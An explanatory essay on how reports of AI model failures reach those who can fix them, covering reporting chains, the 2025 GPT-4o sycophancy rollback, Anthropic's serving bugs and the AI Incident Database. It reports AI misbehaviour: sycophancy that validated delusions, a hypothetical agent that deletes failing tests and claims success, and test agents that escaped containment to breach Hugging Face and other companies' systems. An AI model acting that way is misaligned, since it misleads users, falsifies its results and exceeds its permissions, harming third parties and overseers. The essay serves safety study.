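# How knowledge of AI model failures reaches people who can act on it

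## Who notices when a model fails, and what has to happen next

People use general-purpose AI models for medical questions, customer service, programming and many other tasks, and the models sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw. The person who first sees such a failure can rarely correct it. Only the developer, the company that trained the model, can retrain it, and the deployer, the organisation that built the model into a product or service, is usually the one that has to take that product offline. News of the failure therefore has to reach the developer or the deployer. It may do so through a feedback button, a public database of incidents, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, a developer's own disclosures, a whistleblower, an evaluator who works inside the developer's laboratory, or a legally required report.

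Better testing before release would not catch every failure, because AI systems can behave differently under conditions that nobody tried. People therefore learn much about a system only once it is in use and already able to do harm, as Frase and Dixon argued in *AI Incident Collection* (2023).

### Flaws, hazards, near misses and incidents

Suppose a pharmacy's website has a chatbot that answers questions about children's medicines. The model behind it sometimes drops the decimal point when it reads a dose from a photographed label, so 2.5 millilitres becomes 25. This is a flaw, meaning a behaviour or condition of an AI system that makes it possible to violate a stated policy on safety, security or another matter, whether or not harm has followed. This definition is close to the one in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

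A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, such as the pharmacy running its chatbot all night, when no pharmacist is on duty to check the answers. One night a father reads "25 ml", notices that the spoon in the box holds only 5 ml, and rings a doctor. This is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. A week later a mother measures out the full 25 ml and her child ends up in hospital. This is an incident, an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused or contributed to harm, or crossed a limit that its operator had set. An order for medicine that the chatbot placed against the pharmacy's instructions would also be an incident, even if nobody took the medicine, because the chatbot would have crossed such a limit.

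Definitions of "incident" vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, and laws on AI reporting have their own definitions. One practical reason to separate near misses is that there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If AI is like medicine in this respect, most of the evidence about a dangerous flaw is held by people who were not injured and may never mention it to anyone.

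### What each group can see

Users see the consequences of a model's failure. The mother knows what the chatbot told her, what she did about it and what happened to the child, but the pharmacy's computers record only the chatbot's answer. She cannot see which version of the model answered her, what instructions the pharmacy had given it, or whether many other parents got the same answer. She may not know that the answer was wrong.

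An outside tester is a researcher or red-teamer who does not work for the developer and deliberately looks for flaws. Such testers can find flaws that no user would, and Wei and Heim think some hazards may be discoverable only by them. A tester might give a model photographs of 400 smudged labels and find that it misreads the dose on 60. That proves the failure is possible and gives the developer something to reproduce, but it is weak evidence of how often customers encounter the failure, because the tester chose difficult labels.

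Information about frequency would come from the deployer. The pharmacy knows how many people ask about doses, at what hours, and whether a pharmacist sees the answer before anyone acts on it. It probably also receives the complaints. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26%, and to a government agency 10%. The poll covered consumer products in general, so the figures may not apply to chatbots. If they do, even roughly, complaints about one model will be spread across all the businesses that use it, and no business will be able to tell that the others have the same problem.

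Laboratory staff see models before release. They know how the training went, can compare versions, and may learn of a flaw months before any customer could run into it. But they mostly don't know how customers use the model. An engineer who knows that it misreads decimals one time in a thousand may not know that a pharmacy relies on it overnight. Knowledge also varies among staff, and the engineer who saw the test result is often not the manager who decides on the release.

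A complete record of a serious failure can sit in storage without anyone having opened it. Developers and deployers keep transcripts, which record what a model read, reasoned, wrote and did in one run or conversation. Transcripts are especially long for agents, which are models that take actions with tools over many steps.

Airlines had a similar store of unread records in their flight data recorders. *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) describes how British Airways scanned the recorder from each flight for events outside safe norms, so finding them didn't depend on pilots' willingness to report. Technical managers discussed the more serious events every month with a representative of the pilots' union, who could then talk to the crew without giving the managers their names. A company can have software or another model search transcripts in much the same way, but the search is harder.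 Engineers can define safe ranges for altitude and airspeed in advance, whereas a wrong dose in fluent, helpful prose looks like any other answer until somebody who knows the medicine reads it.

Wei and Heim give a rare measured example of how much is gained by asking several groups for reports instead of one. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reached the federal aviation regulator. Most of the reports came through one central system. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added details to another 7% that someone else had already reported, so including them helped modestly. The gain should be larger for AI, because no group is as well placed to notice AI failures as the people who find a dead bird in an engine are to notice a collision.

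### Six steps from observation to remedy

Before the flaw in the pharmacy's chatbot goes away, someone has to notice the odd dose, recognise it as a failure rather than blame an unusual medicine or their own bad photograph, and report it. Whoever receives the report has to triage it, judging how serious it is and who should deal with it. Someone has to combine it with other reports, because a single wrong dose could be blamed on a smudged label, while thirty suggest a fault in the model. Finally, someone with authority has to act, for example by withdrawing the chatbot, having a pharmacist check its answers, retraining the model or warning the parents.

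Nobody has measured this whole chain for AI, but American investigators have measured a good part of it in hospitals. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took harm events it had already identified among Medicare patients and asked the hospitals what they had known and done about them. The survey covered 266 events at 154 hospitals, and 49% were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Investigators could not tell whether another 16% had been captured. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and fewer still led to improvements.

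The most common reason for missing an event, at 46%, was that staff had not considered what happened to be harm. The office had found the same problem in its 2012 HHS OIG report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Reporting systems then captured an estimated 14% of harm events. Staff had not perceived another 61% as reportable, more than twice the remaining 25%, which were of a kind that they usually reported but this time did not.

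Hospitals did not report most of the captured harm events that they were legally required to report to an outside authority. HHS OIG's companion memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that 15 of the 94 captured events fell under such a requirement and that hospitals reported five of those.

Medical professionals are trained, are with the patient, and have a form for reporting failures. A parent using a chatbot has no training and may not find the reporting form. But the chatbot leaves a transcript, so a failure that everyone missed at the time can still be found later.

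### A simple model with invented numbers

The losses multiply, and a small calculation shows how fast. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose 10,000 customers meet the pharmacy's failure, 20% of them recognise it as one, 2% of those report it, and 25% of the reports survive triage. The number that reach someone who can decide is

10,000 × 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 10.

Of the 2,000 people who knew something was wrong, 40 wrote in and 10 got through.

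Doubling any one of the three rates doubles the result, but the lowest rate can grow by the largest factor before it reaches 100%, so improving it offers the pharmacy the largest possible gain.

| Step | Invented rate | Reports that get through if the rate doubles | Reports that get through at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | 20% | 20 | 50 |
| Report | 2% | 20 | 500 |
| Survive triage | 25% | 20 | 40 |

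Perfect triage would raise the total from 10 to 40. Raising the reporting rate from 2% to 10% would raise it from 10 to 50, even though nine in ten customers who notice the failure would still not report it. Increasing reporting is also likely to be cheaper than increasing recognition, since a visible button might add a few percentage points to the reporting rate, while doubling recognition means teaching another 2,000 customers about doses.

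The model's weakest assumption is that the steps do not affect one another. Suppose the pharmacy's staff have time to read only 40 reports and pass on a quarter of them. If 200 reports arrive, ten still get through, as before. Wei and Heim warn that reports can overwhelm a system in this way, especially if most of them are ordinary product complaints. The calculation also leaves out the value of bringing reports together. Ten people who each receive one report may blame a smudged label and miss a pattern that one person with all ten would see.

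Reports of a rare failure may never get through. At the same rates, each customer who meets the failure has a one in a thousand chance of producing a report that does. If only 500 customers ever meet it, and they act independently, the chance that no report arrives is about 61% (0.999 to the power of 500). This calculation doesn't account for how severe the failure is.

The calculation also leaves out time. Ten reports count the same whether they arrive within a day or after six weeks. But if 10,000 customers encounter the failure every week, about 1,400 have encountered it after one day and 60,000 after six weeks. Delays add up along the chain, whereas rates multiply, and a better rate at one step does not always shorten the wait at another. If the decision-maker acts on the tenth similar report, and ten get through each week, doubling the reporting rate brings the decision forward by three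 or four days. If every report first spends two weeks in a queue, doubling the rate does not shorten that wait.

### Hayek, Turner and Reason

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning because the facts a planner would need exist "solely as the dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" that separate individuals possess. He meant mainly knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a half-empty ship, an idle machine or a surplus in somebody's warehouse, rather than scientific knowledge. Such knowledge is hard to summarize because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in the details that matter for a decision. A monthly count of bad ratings for the pharmacy's chatbot has this defect, since a wrong dose and a rude greeting each add one to the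 total.

Hayek's answer was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn whatever else he needed to know from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Failures of AI models have no such price. When one parent catches a wrong dose, no price changes to alert other pharmacies. Customers may leave, but lost revenue shows up late and does not show whether the chatbot was dangerous or merely dull. Hayek stresses that the users of tin do not need to know why it is scarce. But a developer who wants to repair a model does need to know why it failed, and that requires the photograph, the question, the answer and the model version. The person on the spot can solve only part of the problem, since a pharmacist can switch off one chatbot while the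 same model goes on misreading labels everywhere else. Because no price carries this information, somebody has to write failures down and send the reports on.

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied what happens when nobody notices a failure. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976), he examined the public inquiries into three disasters and found that each had a long prehistory, which he called the incubation period. During this period, which often lasts years, events that conflict with the accepted view of a danger accumulate unnoticed until a precipitating event brings on the disaster. People then rescue what they can, and afterwards revise their beliefs and precautions.

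One of the three was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. There had been earlier slides at Aberfan itself. The official tribunal, quoted in Petley's *Aberfan* (2016), pointed to one from 1944 that was still clearly visible on the mountainside, though nobody had established its causes. The National Coal Board kept tipping waste without a complete survey, boreholes or proper drainage.

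Turner's book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) classifies the reasons such signals go unheeded, which are summarised in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work. People hold rigid beliefs about what can go wrong, focus on a decoy problem that hides a larger one, or dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders. Information gets lost in complicated situations. Precautions fall out of date, or people stop following them without anyone remarking on it. People are also reluctant to fear the worst. Turner used the term "variable disjunction of information" for a condition close to the one Hayek described. As quoted in Management-Issues' *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, it arises when several parties handle one problem but cannot obtain the same information about it, so each has a different idea of what the problem is. Turner also saw that power matters, because powerful organisations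 can specify which hazards they recognise.

Turner's method has a weakness that the sociologist Charles Perrow described in a passage the retrospective quotes. Accident investigators examine only the systems that failed. After a disaster, they can nearly always find a memo that foretold it, but it is much harder to find out how many equally worried memos were followed by no disaster. Turner cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. The same caution applies when someone produces an early warning after an AI failure.

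People are usually reluctant to admit their mistakes, according to the psychologist James Reason. Reporting is extra work, people doubt that management will act on it, they would often rather forget what happened, and above all they fear reprisals against themselves or their colleagues. A "reporting culture" is an organisational climate in which people report their errors and near misses anyway. Reason drew five conditions for such a culture from two successful aviation reporting schemes: protection from discipline as far as practicable, confidentiality, separation of those who collect reports from those who can punish, quick and useful feedback, and a form that is easy to complete. Reason did not want a blanket amnesty, because workers would find it neither credible nor just when someone had been reckless.

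The evidence that this works is encouraging but a little thin. At British Airways, the rate at which crews filed safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number of reports in the severe and high-risk categories, which the airline assigned itself, fell by two thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. In a Swedish study of workplace accidents, a new reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from workers but no significant drop in accidents. The severity of injuries fell, by 56%, only after researchers trained people to recognise and interpret critical incidents, and even then accidents were as frequent as before. Like the hospital figures, this is evidence that a reporting channel is of little use to people who do not know what to report.

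Reason wrote about employees who report their own slips. Laboratory staff are in a somewhat similar position and could lose their careers, so protection and confidentiality matter a great deal to them. A parent reporting a chatbot isn't admitting an error of their own, and probably cares more about an easy form and some sign that a person read the report.

For any actual failure, there are five things to find out. Who first understood that something was wrong? A computer record that nobody had understood doesn't count. How long did the knowledge take to reach someone with authority, and how much longer did that person take to act? Did it reach them through the official channel or some other route? Who was able to act, the deployer (who could switch off one product) or the developer (who could change the model for everyone)? And what did they do once they knew?

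## What users noticed in the ChatGPT update of April 2025

In the last week of April 2025, ChatGPT flattered its users so heavily that many complained publicly. OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of being accurate or useful. Some of its behaviour was more serious than flattery. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two post-mortems, reported that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. User complaints helped get the update withdrawn within five days, though users had probably also contributed to the problem by clicking thumbs-up on answers they liked.

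### Good test results and a few uneasy experts

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a mixture of reward signals for whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

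Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, which was not the danger here. In an A/B test, a small number of ChatGPT users got the new version, and their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

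None of these testers named sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and researchers there were studying emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than an unease that nobody could quantify, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call".

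The A/B test deserved less weight than it got. Thumbs-up clicks had helped train the model and were also among the test's measures, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the test. The expert testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

Still, Perrow's caution about memos that turn up after a disaster applies here. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and it gave no figure for how often testers had felt uneasy about a release that turned out fine. If they had doubts about every release, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem.

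### From Thursday to Tuesday

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts how users soon complained that the model was annoying and had new bugs, then reported that it had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and validated conspiracy theories. Some posts came from ordinary use, and others from people who deliberately gave the model absurd or alarming prompts to see what it would approve of. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user quoted the line "You are divine and chosen." By 30 April several journalists had contacted the software developer and blogger Simon Willison about the story (Willison, 2025).

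OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Roughly three days passed between the first release and the first remedy. The delay may have been longer, since Dai and colleagues date the update to the third week of April, some days before OpenAI does.

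The testers had sensed that something was wrong before release, but users were the first to say clearly what it was. Their reports reached OpenAI quickly because a single change had affected many people at once, and because OpenAI both trains the model and runs ChatGPT, so complaints didn't have to pass from a deployer to a developer. The evidence was also funny, which helped it spread. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough count of how many people had the same complaint.

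OpenAI might not have responded this way to a problem that was harder to share. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT had apparently fed "spiritual delusions". Many of these crises had been going on for weeks, so the late-April update could not be the whole cause. Dai and colleagues knew of no comparable public explanation from OpenAI for these cases. The obvious reason is that restoring an old model does not fix a problem that builds up over long conversations. They also speculated that a pattern is easier to dismiss when Reddit threads and magazine articles tell one person's story at a time.

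OpenAI's most important reform gave testers a formal way to influence launch decisions. The company said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B results looked good. It did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, to stop a launch. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before release, to consider letting volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

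### A month of complaints about Claude

Users of Anthropic's model Claude waited much longer that summer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces their complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the model. The first appeared on 5 August and sent some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers meant for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. Users started to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback.

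Suppose, for illustration, that users dislike 5% of answers normally and 10% of answers from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests sent to the wrong servers, the overall share of disliked answers rises from 5% to 5.04%. Nobody would notice that rise on a chart, although an affected user may be right that something has changed.

Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes made the model skip the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. In my invented example, dislikes would now be at 5.8%.

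 Complaints jumped that same day, yet staff did not immediately connect them with a change that looked so ordinary.

The reports were also contradictory. Once a user's request had reached a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so one person could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some users concluded that Anthropic was deliberately degrading the model to save money (noted in Willison, 2025), which the company denied. Users were right that the responses had got worse but, by Anthropic's account, wrong about the cause, which they couldn't see.

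Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and made its first repairs on 2 and 4 September, about a month after the first bug appeared. User reports helped again after engineers had found the word-selection bug in one model. The engineers noticed complaints about another model, Claude Opus 3, that matched the same bug, and they rolled back the change there on 12 September. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the matter as resolved on 17 September.

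Anthropic's own evaluations had missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis, because Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. A thumbs-down in the app can therefore be more useful than an angry post elsewhere, because it can include the conversation. The company has promised more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on its live systems, and better tools for investigating feedback while protecting users' privacy.

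### Failures that users like or cannot see

The April update caused an outcry because its flattery was so crude, and a milder version might have gone on pleasing people. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024, nearly a year before the sycophantic update.

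Many of these posts were grateful. Among posts about therapy, 20% also told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts in one week expressed frustration with a version, objected to the loss of GPT-4o or mourned missing conversations. At least 406 of them involved emotional engagement, although an OpenAI study had estimated that under 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social-emotional matters. This doesn't prove that the attached users were harmed, and some may well have benefited. A developer relying on complaints would have learned that people missed GPT-4o, but very little about whether it had been good for them.

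The same researchers built a monitoring method that would have raised an alarm on 29 October 2024 about the growth in therapy posts. It compares how often a topic comes up with how often it came up before, and keeps the chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit however long the monitoring lasts. This is promising, but the researchers chose to track therapy already knowing that it would matter. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alarm at about the same time, and OpenAI would probably not have treated those as a warning. When the researchers used topic definitions learned only from ChatGPT's first few months, the therapy alarm never went off.

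Other failures are invisible to the user. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the failing test and reports success. The result looks like success to the programmer, who may even click thumbs-up.

Omissions are also hard to see, because the reader has to know what was left out. AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in three scribes already in use, lists 618 verified findings. In 53 of them, the note left out a working diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud. In one case, the doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but no diagnosis. The doctor who saw the patient can catch this by remembering the conversation, but the next doctor to read the note probably can't. Someone has to compare the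 output with a record of what happened to find failures of this kind. Developers have sometimes found harmful conversations only months later, in stored transcripts.

### Aggregated individual reporting

When users notice a failure, a developer still has to work out whether it is part of a pattern or an isolated incident. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a system for this called aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and certain findings lead to action, such as restoring an earlier model. People who are affected but don't use the system can also report. For example, someone could report that a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks, which matters when the partner is delighted and so unlikely to report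 it.

Most existing channels lack one of these parts. Public incident databases mostly collect news events about many different AI systems, and bug bounties usually deal with one report at a time. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must answer it, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints. The American vaccine reporting system, VAERS, is closer to what they want. Its administrators are less concerned with any single report of a side effect than with whether one vaccine has unusually many reports.

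A reporting system's effectiveness depends largely on who runs it. A developer can check its own logs and change the model, but it can also ignore or conceal what it finds. An outside organisation can put pressure on the developer through the press or the courts, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money. A deployer has some influence over the developer and full control over how its own staff use the product.

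A large American hospital system has tried something like the deployer's version. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the comments its doctors sent from within a scribe app. The doctors sent 467 comments over 50,123 patient encounters, fewer than one per hundred. The comments were useful. The largest group of safety-related comments, with 72, concerned medication errors such as wrong names and doses. But 415 of the 470 doctors never commented, and one doctor sent 151 comments.

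The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine and seems to reflect one sleep specialist who commented often. The scribe may be poor at sleep medicine, or that specialist may have been unusually willing to report. Other doctors' silence is also hard to interpret, because a doctor can correct a note without telling anyone.

Besides counting such comments, developers can investigate them individually. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a channel that received about 107 comments in three months and linked each to an internal investigation. Some led to a fix, and others turned out to be misunderstandings. One type of problem, in which one patient's data contaminated another's, went to engineers for longer study because the cause was unclear. A single report of that kind is worth investigating even if no one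 else has complained. A team can investigate every comment when there are only a hundred or so, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users cannot.

### When one group files more than its share

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for the sleep specialist's problem on a larger scale. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. If its share of the reports is much larger, the system may be harming that group more than others.

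Parents of newborns might make up 10% of the pharmacy chatbot's users but file 22 of the first 100 reports of wrong doses. If they were no different from other users, they would file 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Twenty-two is four standard deviations above that average, and chance alone would produce 22 or more reports about three times in ten thousand.

So chance is a poor explanation, but two good ones remain. The labels on infant drops may be smaller, so that the model misreads them more often. Or new parents may be more anxious, check every dose and complain more readily when one looks wrong. Let *p* be the group's share of users, *h* how many times as often its members encounter the failure as other users do, and *k* how many times as readily they report it. Their expected share of the reports is then

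*pkh* / (*pkh* + 1 − *p*).

If new parents encounter the failure as often as everyone else (*h* = 1) but are 2.5 times as likely to report it (*k* = 2.5), their share of reports is 0.25 / 1.15, or about 22%. The pharmacy observed this share, so excess harm isn't needed to explain it. Because the share depends only on the product of *k* and *h*, other values with the same product fit equally well.

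| Readiness to report (*k*) | Frequency of the failure (*h*) | Expected reports out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 22 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 22 |

In the last row, new parents get wrong doses half as often as other users but still file more than twice their share of reports. Collecting more reports would not tell the pharmacy which row applies. Even 10,000 would only give it a very precise figure for the group's share of reports.

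Dai and colleagues deal with this by making the assumption explicit. Suppose a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of users, and its members file at most *b* times as many reports per failure as the population average. Then they experience the failure at least β/*b* times as often as the average. Here β is 2.2. The average includes the new parents, so if they report 2.5 times as readily as everybody else, *b* is 2.5 / 1.15, or 2.17. The lower bound on their failure rate is then 2.2 / 2.17, or about 1 times the average. If the pharmacy had good reason to think that *b* was no more than 1.25, the same reports would suggest a rate at least 1.76 times the average, before allowing for chance.

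Their test also accounts for reports arriving one by one. It limits the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group, however often an administrator checks, whereas an ordinary significance test run every morning would eventually raise a false alarm by chance. The researchers applied their test to the real sequence of VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. One form of the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after only 61 reports. As with the therapy posts, the researchers already knew which problem to look for.

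They also simulated complaints from people refused a mortgage by one of three large American lenders. They wanted to detect refusals of applicants with healthy finances. In one setting, when those applicants were the most likely to complain, the test needed an average of 316 reports, and the first group it flagged suffered such refusals at 1.69 times the average rate. When applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, their misleading reports made the test faster but less accurate. It flagged a group after only 95 reports, and that group's rate was 1.47 times the average.

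To separate the two explanations, the pharmacy needs data that do not depend on who chose to report. It could randomly select 1,000 conversations about doses with new parents and 1,000 with other customers, and have a pharmacist check them against the photographed labels. If the model gives wrong doses to 50 of the new parents and 20 of the other customers, the extra harm to new parents is real. If it gives wrong doses to about 20 in each group, the new parents are just better at reporting. The pharmacy would have to decide who may read those conversations, a problem Anthropic also faced.

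An easier method is to look at a failure that affected everyone equally, such as an hour in which the chatbot gave every customer the same wrong opening times. If new parents also filed 22% of those complaints, they probably just complain more readily, though people may be more willing to report a wrong dose than a wasted journey. If the parents' share has been 22% for years, that also suggests habit. A jump from 10% to 22% just after a model update suggests that the update is responsible, unless a parents' forum had urged its members to write in that week.

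The answer changes what the pharmacy should do. If the model misreads infant drops, the developer should fix that and the pharmacy should warn new parents in the meantime. If new parents just report more readily, wrong doses are equally common among the other 90% of customers, and most of those who received one haven't noticed or haven't reported it. If everyone had reported as readily as the new parents, the pharmacy would have received about 217 reports instead of 100.

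## What the AI Incident Database collects and misses

The AI Incident Database is a free public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI, and anyone can submit a report. It is meant to give everyone the same record. A complaint to OpenAI or Anthropic may improve that company's model, but other companies with similar products learn nothing from it.

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in 2018 as a spreadsheet, and it opened to the public in November 2020. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the aviation and nuclear power industries already recorded their failures systematically, while companies working on AI kept repeating one another's mistakes. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, helped at first. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit that McGregor directs, now runs the database.

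The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), which gives each publicly known software weakness a single number so that researchers, companies and governments know they are discussing the same one. The AI Incident Database also assigns numbers, but to events. A CVE number identifies something an engineer can repair, whereas one flaw in an AI model may cause thousands of events.

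The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to the slides for McGregor's talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Its incident numbers had passed 1,850 by late 2026. Most reports are press articles, but some are lawsuits, official notices or companies' own statements. In mid-November, the database's home page featured a Slovenian medical association's warning about a doctored video and a Japanese city's notice that its self-driving bus had hit a wall.

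### How Incident 1604 got its entry

Submissions go into a queue, and an editor decides whether each describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. Because an allegation is enough, many titles contain the word "reportedly".

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) concerns agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. They escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July but did not know which model was behind it, as Axios recounts in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own. The database's editors created the entry the next day.

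Daniel Atherton, the editor, had no exact date for the event. Hugging Face had described intruders moving through its systems over the weekend before its announcement, so Atherton chose 11 July and explained the inference in a note. The entry lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer, and OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties.

The entry in the AI Incident Database grew from three reports in an early version to eight in a later one and twelve by late November, including three statements by the two companies. In September outside researchers published a technical reconstruction of the attack. Atherton's timeline now mentions nearly a million shortened links that the agents created, and includes a caution that some of the actions they attempted may not have succeeded.

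Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July placed Incident 1604 in a broad group of eleven incidents about agents and cybersecurity. Two more detailed classification schemes are available. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records the kind of harm and whether it is tangible. The other, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what a system was for, how it worked and the technical cause of its failure, marking each cause as known or only potential. For Incident 1604, an annotator might mark the software vulnerability that let the agents out as known, because OpenAI described it, and mark any explanation of why the agents looked for it as potential.

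Annotating incidents in detail is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the database had more than 750 incidents. Annotators had applied the CSET scheme to 214 of them and a second scheme to 188.

### One incident or many

A popular chatbot can fail thousands of people in the same way. Editors list these repeats under the original incident as "variants", which are events with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an incident already in the database. Unlike other incidents, a variant doesn't need a report from outside the database. If the mother's story about the pharmacy chatbot already had an entry, the father who caught the wrong dose could add his near miss himself.

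Two decisions from the summer of 2026 show how much the database's incident count depends on its editors' judgement. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, and the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* lists these cases as three incidents, numbered 1627 to 1629. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which the database treats as one incident. Both choices are reasonable, since the Anthropic cases involved different models and different victims, while the institute identified no real-world harm. But someone counting entries will find three for Anthropic's announcement and one for the institute's.

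Analysts need a date for each incident to study trends, but some harms have no single date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the discriminatory parts entered the process, and the harm continued after the accusations, when many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues see a tension between treating the scandal as one event and treating each family's experience as its own incident.

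The date the database gives for an incident may be when it was announced rather than when it happened. All three Anthropic incidents are dated 30 July 2026, but Anthropic found them by reviewing its stored evaluation records, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day, so 30 July is presumably when it announced them. A researcher who used these dates to measure how long the incidents took to become public would get a delay of zero.

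Harm to a whole society is even harder to record as an incident. In Incident 348, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud most heavily to people who already doubted the result. No particular viewer was clearly harmed, but the editors included the incident because polarised politics may harm everyone.

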